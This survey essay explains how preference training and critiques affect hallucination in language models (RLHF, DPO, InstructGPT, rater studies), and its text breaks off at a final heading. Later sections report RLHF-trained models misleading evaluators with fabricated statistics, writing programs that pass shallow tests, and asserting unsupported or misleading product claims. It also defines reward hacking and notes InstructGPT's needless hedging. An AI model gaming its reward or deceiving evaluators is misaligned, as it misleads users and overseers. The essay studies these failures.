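# Training language models on human preferences and written critiques to reduce hallucination

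## Hallucination and the ways feedback enters training

A large language model writes by assigning probabilities to what might come next in a text. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by a document the model was given. Some methods for reducing hallucination train the model further on judgments of its answers, in which people or other models choose between two answers or describe what is wrong with one. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in 2022, mainly to make them follow instructions, with truthfulness as one of several goals.

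### Two kinds of error

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. These are failures of factuality, the agreement of a model's statements with the world.

The other kind of error is a departure from a supplied document. *Cognitive Mirage*, a 2023 survey by Ye, Liu and colleagues, includes a short biographical note on the Czech tennis player Daniel Vacek, which gives 1990 as the year he turned professional. If a model summarizing that note writes 1992, the summary contradicts its source. If the model instead adds Vacek's height, the summary still departs from its source, even if the height is right. Factual consistency, the agreement of a model's statements with a document it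 was given, is therefore separate from factuality, and a perfectly consistent summary of a mistaken document will repeat the mistake.

Many papers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, but they don't always define the terms the same way. In tasks such as summarization, Ye and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it adds material that is hard to verify. Kalai and colleagues call it extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. For training, the difference that matters is how a claim can be checked. Anyone with the source document can check a summary against it, but checking a person's birthday requires outside evidence, which may not be available if the person is obscure.

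### From pretraining to feedback

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text, and picks up both facts and errors from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it half the time. Removing every error from the text would not entirely solve the problem, since Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a model fitted to error-free text. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

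A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that such a model may respond to a question with more questions, since ordinary text contains passages like that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to reproduce, token by token, good answers that people have written to sample prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors.

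In the next stage, training on feedback, the model writes the answers and someone else assesses them. The most common form of assessment is the comparison, or preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in bulk by asking contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

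A comparison carries very little information. If a model writes two 300-word biographies and a rater prefers the first, the label applies to each biography as a whole. It does not show which date was wrong in the second, or whether the rater noticed any dates. Goldberg notes that the signal arrives only at the end of the answer, so the training method has to assign credit to individual parts. The label also does not record whether the preferred answer was slightly better or the only one without a serious error.

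A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, often with an instruction for fixing it. A critique of the summary above might read, "The note gives 1990, not 1992; change the year." Standard training methods, however, need either text to imitate or a number to increase, so someone has to convert the critique into one of these. A critique can also be wrong, and a confident false correction does more damage than a single mistaken preference vote. In their survey of ways to correct hallucinations, Ye and colleagues group learning from human preferences, self-evaluation and tool-assisted criticism as "assessment feedback", one of five categories.

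### Turning comparisons into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a model, usually a modified copy of the fine-tuned language model, that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Write $y_w$ for the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected. The reward model treats the gap between their scores as a prediction of the rater's choice:

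$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores predict a 50% chance that the rater prefers $y_w$. A gap of 1 predicts 73%, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

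where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. A pair with a gap of 1 in the right direction contributes 0.31 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction contributes 1.31, so training pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, making the average score of their contractors' own written answers 0. Because the scores are relative, no particular score indicates that an answer is true. When both answers in a pair contain falsehoods, the reward model still learns to score the preferred one higher.

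The second step adjusts the language model itself. In this setting the usual name for it is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

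The first term is the average reward of answers that the policy generates ($\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts). The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those the raters saw. On very different answers, the policy can find text that scores well for bad reasons. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

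This procedure involves several models and a great deal of sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from the known solution to the objective above, which is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the starting probabilities, multiplies each by an amount that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the total is 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The quantity $Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, where only the gap counts, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy directly. Write $h_\theta(y)$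 for the reward that the policy itself implies for an answer $y$, without the part that cancels:

$$h_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss puts this quantity where the reward model's score used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons over which $\mathbb{E}$ averages. The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is held to the starting model. The ratio inside $h_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began.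 When training starts, the ratio is 1 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

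### Why feedback might cure what imitation cannot

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation itself causes hallucination. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to read answers off that graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, "Solo". If the film is in the graph, the model learns to retrieve the title from it. If the film is missing, the model learns to make up a title, and this habit generalizes even though the training answer was correct.

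Goldberg wrote the argument out at greater length, crediting Schulman. He limits it to questions that a model must answer from memory, and thinks imitation works well when the facts are in a supplied text. The people who write the training answers do not know what the model knows, so they cannot leave out the harmful examples. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same problem, because the two models know different things. The weaker model may learn to invent facts that the stronger model knew, and to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but the stronger model could not. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* similarly argues that imitation in general can spoil calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, because the demonstrator may know more than the model.

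Feedback avoids teaching the model to guess because the assessor judges the model's own answers. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so nearly every guess the model samples gets a low score, and guessing becomes less likely. Answers based on what the model knows mostly score high, and nobody has to list what it knows. Goldberg counts any method with an external judge as reinforcement learning for this purpose, so the argument does not depend on a particular algorithm. It can fail, however, when the assessor sees answers from other models, as DPO allows. The preferred answer may then contain facts the model being trained has never learned, which can again teach it to guess.

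Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) later tested the first half of the argument experimentally, which Schulman's example and Goldberg's essay did not do. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

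That fits the argument, but the cause may be different. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 questions they already answered reliably and 8,000 they never got right, then tested them on other questions from the reliable group. In the main model, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the team left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady. To find the reason, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. A million places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The form of the names should not have mattered if fine-tuning had simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knew.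 The new facts seem to damage stored facts about similar things.

I would not read this as a refutation of Schulman, 

because Kaplan and colleagues count as a hallucination only a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. The film title in his example is something the model never knew. On questions of that sort Kang and colleagues found in 2024, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes their work, that a fine-tuned model's answers imitate the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. That is close to what Schulman predicted.

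Goldberg's stronger claim, that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, looks overstated. Kaplan and colleagues still trained by imitation, but cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot. This penalty is similar to the $\beta$ term in RLHF. Developers can also estimate what a model knows and edit the training answers to match. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know*, and it reduced hallucination and increased refusals. A reader replying to Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's imitation-trained models had hallucinated less than its feedback-trained ones, although that measurement concerned departures from supplied text, which Goldberg sets aside.

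The second half of the argument, that feedback will discourage guessing, holds only if the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer and sometimes abstains, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Schulman thought that models have such a sign, at least for simple questions. Abstaining must already occur because the formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that the starting model almost never gives will therefore stay rare unless its reward is very large, and training cannot reward an answer that is never sampled. For this reason, both Schulman and Goldberg suggest first teaching the model to say "I don't know" by imitation, then using feedback to teach it when to say so.

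Abstaining must also score higher than answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues observe that guessing is always better than abstaining when a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Finally, the assessor has to recognize when the model is guessing. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his talk that raters often lack the information to verify a claim, and that they approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

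## Collecting human comparisons that reward accuracy

How reliably raters favor true answers depends on the prompts, the instructions, the evidence they see and the time they have. OpenAI described these choices in detail for InstructGPT, so it is a useful example, although it dates from 2022 and its base model, GPT-3, is obsolete.

### Choosing prompts and sampling answers

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. They removed near-duplicates and prompts containing personal information, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. They put all of a user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the final tests used prompts from users whose prompts the models had not trained on. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, of which contractors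 had written about 6,600.

About 46% of the prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. Open questions, which a model has to answer from memory, made up 12%, and summarization made up 4%. Choosing between two made-up stories does not train a reward model to recognize correct dates or names. A developer who mainly wants fewer false statements therefore needs a much larger share of prompts whose answers someone can check.

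The prompt set should also include questions with false premises. Ouyang and colleagues had few of these in theirs, and thought this was why InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model cited unnamed experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

For each prompt, the model then writes several answers. For InstructGPT, most answers came from models fine-tuned only with supervised learning, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The answers need to differ in accuracy, because if they all give the same wrong birthday, no ranking can favor the right one. Developers can also repeat the cycle with new answers from the improved policy, so that raters also see its current mistakes.

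### Instructing raters and recording their choices

OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with researchers, both in ranking answers and in spotting sensitive content such as toxic or violent text. None of the four selection criteria dealt specifically with fact-checking. Contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it hallucinated. They then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, so if a contractor marked an answer as hallucinated but ranked it first, the model would still be trained to score it highest.

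Whether human comparisons reward accuracy depends on what the instructions prioritize. When contractors labeled training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. It told contractors to rank the more truthful answer higher unless the other was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the topic was not high-stakes, such as medical advice.

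If a user asks for five books on beekeeping, one answer might list five titles, one of them invented, and another might list three real ones. A contractor following the training rule could reasonably pick the first answer, while one following the evaluation rule would usually pick the second. Ouyang and colleagues knew about this mismatch. Putting truthfulness first in training would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, and they left that decision for later work.

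Instructions that favor caution can also lead to needless hedging. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Raters who do not know the answer cannot tell a justified hedge from an empty one, so if they are told to reward hedging, they will reward both.

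### Measuring agreement

Developers give some comparisons to more than one rater to measure how consistent the labels are. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3%.

A simple model gives a sense of what 72.6% means. Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

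$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting $A = 0.726$ gives $p \approx 0.84$, which means that about one label in six is wrong. In practice, labelers make more errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart, so the error rate is higher than this for hard pairs and lower for easy ones. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each of most comparisons, so a second label rarely corrected a mistake.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two raters who both believe that coughing can stop a heart attack will agree when they judge an answer that says so. A better check is to have someone look up the facts for a sample of the comparisons and count how often the raters chose the more accurate answer.

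Developers can also show a rater the same item twice to check for consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences are not real, because people with no opinion will produce one when asked. In ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

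Those ratings concern values, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect steadier judgments where one answer is clearly better. Judgments about a wrong date should be steadier if the rater can look up the date. A rater who can't look it up has to guess, like a survey respondent with no opinion. Repeating the question will expose some of that guessing, but not a rater who mistakes confident prose for accuracy every time.

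### What the comparisons did for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways, one of which was the hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks such as summarization. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its answers on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

That comparison combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), separates them, giving hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning therefore produced the whole improvement, and preference training then more than doubled the hallucination rate. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT, and OpenAI does not explain the difference, but both figures are well above 7.8%.

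The other measure was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of common misconceptions. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so testers usually also report how many answers were both truthful and informative. The table shows these scores for the largest models alongside the hallucination rates from the blog post, which combine all model sizes.

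| Model | Hallucination, closed-domain tasks | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | 28% | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8% | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 17% | 71% | 69% |

On TruthfulQA, the preference stage made truthful answers informative much more often. According to automatic graders, nearly half of the supervised model's truthful answers were uninformative, while almost all of InstructGPT's were informative. Based on human evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues call the gain over GPT-3 "small but significant", and their smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is a different failing from inventing an obscure person's birthday.

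The instruction to put helpfulness first is one possible reason why the same training would reduce misconceptions but increase inventions. Answer length is another. The answers that contractors wrote for the supervised model to imitate averaged 38 tokens on contractors' own prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this model's output might be very short. A longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each claim had a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four claims would contain an invention 8% of the time, and one with nine claims 17% of the time. The published rates count answers, not claims, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. They do show that training on comparisons collected for general helpfulness can give users more invented material than imitation alone.

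### Summaries that raters could check

Summarization should be the easiest task in which to catch fabrication, since the rater has the source at hand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the first large attempt in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training models on comparisons between summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts. They described the resulting models as "smart copiers" because they had learned to lift sentences from the source. Copying helps a model avoid fabrication, and even a hurried rater can verify a copied sentence. The raters liked the copied summaries, but the researchers thought many of them were poor and suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb, such as favoring copied text.

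The team changed how it worked with raters in a follow-up project the next year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained raters with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. They also trained the model only on Reddit posts, where simple copying produces bad summaries. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

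Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to score summaries from 1 to 7 on each of several qualities, including accuracy, meaning how far the source post supported the summary's statements. The models trained on comparisons beat the supervised ones on accuracy, coverage and coherence, with the largest gain in coverage. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the preference stage made factual consistency worse. The posts in the summarization study were short and the target summaries ran to no more than 48 tokens, so raters had much less to check and models had less room to add unsupported statements.

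The reward model also learned to detect some factual errors without labels for individual errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The reward model was less reliable when an edit improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while human raters preferred that version 76% of the time.

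Collecting the training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. For a developer with a fixed budget, that is a reason to spend on supervising raters before spending on more comparisons.

### Errors that raters overlook

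Outside summarization, a rater may have to search for evidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well crowdworkers do this, using model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group marked each answer for specific errors, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and departures from the supplied text lowered it much less.

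Workers also found factual errors hard to identify. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. To test workers' attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt. Workers rightly called these irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual, even though an irrelevant statement can still be true. Their bad overall impression of the answers seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

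In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers by giving models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They then checked a sample of the answers themselves. When models had no instruction about tone, the researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of answers, while crowdworkers reported them in 4.3%. The figures were 24.6% and 2.2% for assertive answers, and 12.5% and 7.1% for cautious ones. Relative to the researchers' rate, crowdworkers reported about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, a tenth in assertive answers and more than half in cautious ones.

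These ratios are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers were also shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and the figures leave out refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction. But the gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is too wide for these problems to explain. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores, at 0.68. Comparisons collected this way would fairly often favor a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, and a policy trained on them can learn the same bias.

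One possible reason is that the workers spent little time on each pair of answers. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker took less than three minutes to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error, using Wikipedia or Google for the facts.

### Asking raters for more than a preference

The cheapest remedy is to ask a separate question about accuracy before asking for an overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when the workers had checked for those errors first. Workers were paid £0.30 a pair for an overall score, and checking for errors cost twice as much. The extra money is well spent when the rater has the source document, as in Stiennon and colleagues' project. The question helps less with claims about the world, because workers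 in Hosking's experiment missed most of the errors even when asked about accuracy directly. A developer should also use the accuracy ratings in training, for example by dropping pairs in which the preferred response contains a known error. OpenAI recorded hallucinations for InstructGPT but trained only on the rankings.

Another remedy is to supply the evidence with the answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and cite them in its answers. Raters could then judge whether the quotations supported the claims, without doing their own research. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. However, a model can win raters' preference by citing convincing sources instead of reliable ones.

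Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether each answer from their model, GopherCite, was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of factual search questions and 67% of the time on a set of questions calling for longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false, and TruthfulQA exposes this problem well. For example, a quotation from a folk-remedy website could easily support the claim that coughing stops heart attacks.

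Quoted evidence lets raters judge whether an answer is consistent with the quotations, which they do better than judging whether it is true. This requires a search system, and raters must spend time reading the quotations. Quoting evidence makes most sense for questions about the world that raters could not otherwise check, provided that decent sources exist. Model-written critiques can also help raters by pointing out possible errors.

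Raters give more precise feedback when they label parts of an answer than when they only choose the better answer overall. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark the faulty parts of long answers, using reference passages to check the facts. They trained separate reward models for factual errors, for irrelevant or repetitive text and for missing information. The factual reward model scored every sentence, so a false sentence was penalized without lowering the reward for the true ones around it. The resulting policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. Because the reward models are separate, a developer can also give accuracy more weight later without collecting new labels.

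This method requires raters to judge every sentence, so it is worth using for long answers that mix true and false statements. For one-sentence answers, it adds almost nothing to asking whether the answer is accurate.

Raters can also correct the errors they find. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to models that describe images, which often mention objects that are not in the image. Raters rewrote only the wrong words, so the original and corrected descriptions formed a preference pair that was identical except for the error. A variant of DPO then gave extra weight to the changed words. Training on about 1,400 corrections reduced the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. Yu and colleagues report that this beat a rival method trained on 10,000 human comparisons.

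Each correction takes more effort than a click, but it leaves little doubt about what the rater objected to. A rater may prefer one of two unrelated descriptions for its tone or length, whereas a preference between descriptions that differ only in whether there is a cup on the table has to be about the cup. The method suits tasks where labels are scarce and the rater can check the truth in an image or a document. It is riskier when the model answers questions from memory, because the rater may write in a fact that the model never learned, which could encourage the model to guess. In those cases, deleting the false claim may be safer than replacing it.

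## How preference training can make a model less truthful

Training on comparisons moves a model toward the answers raters choose. If raters miss many errors and dislike hedging, this training can move the model toward false answers.

Suppose a user asks when a little-known chemist was born. One answer is true but hedged: "Probably in the autumn of 1931, though I'm not certain." The other is confident and false: "On 3 July 1931." Raters who catch the error reject the false answer. Raters who miss it have only the wording to go on, and in this example they choose the hedged answer 30% of the time. If raters catch a share $c$ of errors, the true answer wins with probability

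$$P = c + 0.3\,(1-c)$$

The true answer wins more than half of comparisons only if $c$ is greater than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported only about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers. At that rate, the true answer would win 37% of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can magnify the imbalance. A reward model that fits a 63–37 split scores the false answer about 0.53 higher. The formula for the best policy divides that gap by $\beta$ before exponentiating it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts equally likely to give either answer would, after training to the best policy, give the false one about 200 times as often. Real training usually stops short of the best policy, but it still makes the false answer more likely. More comparisons from the same raters would not help, because they would only measure the 63% more precisely.

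The raters' taste in wording matters as much as the share of errors they catch. If raters who missed an error chose at random, catching even a few errors would make the true answer win more than half the time. If those who missed an error chose the true, hedged answer only 10% of the time, raters overall would have to catch about 44% of errors for it to win half the time.

### Wrong answers that people approve

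*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The researchers trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

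For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

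They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
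|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, the evaluators in the top row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

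The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited the model's fabricated statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests.

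Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. The same kind of training worked with this reward, so the problem was the choice of reward.

The checking in this experiment was weak, because nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes and the programming reward was deliberately designed to imitate superficial testing. The results show what can happen under such conditions, but not how often it happens at companies with better-supervised raters. Time pressure cannot explain everything, however, because the people whose judgments trained the reward model in the top row had no time limit, and the evaluators had the same limit before and after RLHF.

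### Claims with nothing behind them

Customers often cannot check whether a phone supports 5G before buying it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 1,200 simulated shopping scenarios. In each one, an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature choose among three products, and the customer sees only their prices. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information either way, for a total of 3,600 test cases.

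One study compared the open model Llama 3 8B with a version tuned with RLHF for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a feature, the original model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases, and the tuned model in 84.5%. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of the tuned model's responses received the top rating.

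The title uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who meant speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it seems to believe. They estimate the belief $p$ by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives to "true". The claim $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

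$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|, \qquad r(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{d}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind assertions and denials, $d$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements the model asserts. The quantity $r$ is an ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable. Suppose a model asserts half of a set of statements, its average belief is 0.8 for those it asserts and 0.2 for those it denies, and $d$ is 0.35. The index is then 0.14. If the model later asserts 90% of the statements and the averages move to 0.52 and 0.32, with $d$ unchanged, the index rises to 0.83.

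A model whose claims match its beliefs has a low index, even if those beliefs are false. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes also has a low index, and only the sign of $r$ distinguishes the two. In the shopping scenarios, RLHF raised the index by 0.285. It affected the model's estimates of what was true less than its reporting of them, so teaching the model more facts would not have solved the problem.

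Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became 57.8% more frequent and harmed customers' decisions the most. An automated fact-checker that looks up each claim separately would pass an answer that praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its risks.

The shopping scenarios are an extreme case. On a broader benchmark covering 100 kinds of assistant, four types of misleading language, including paltering, rose by only about 8% to 10%.

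### Telling users what they want to hear

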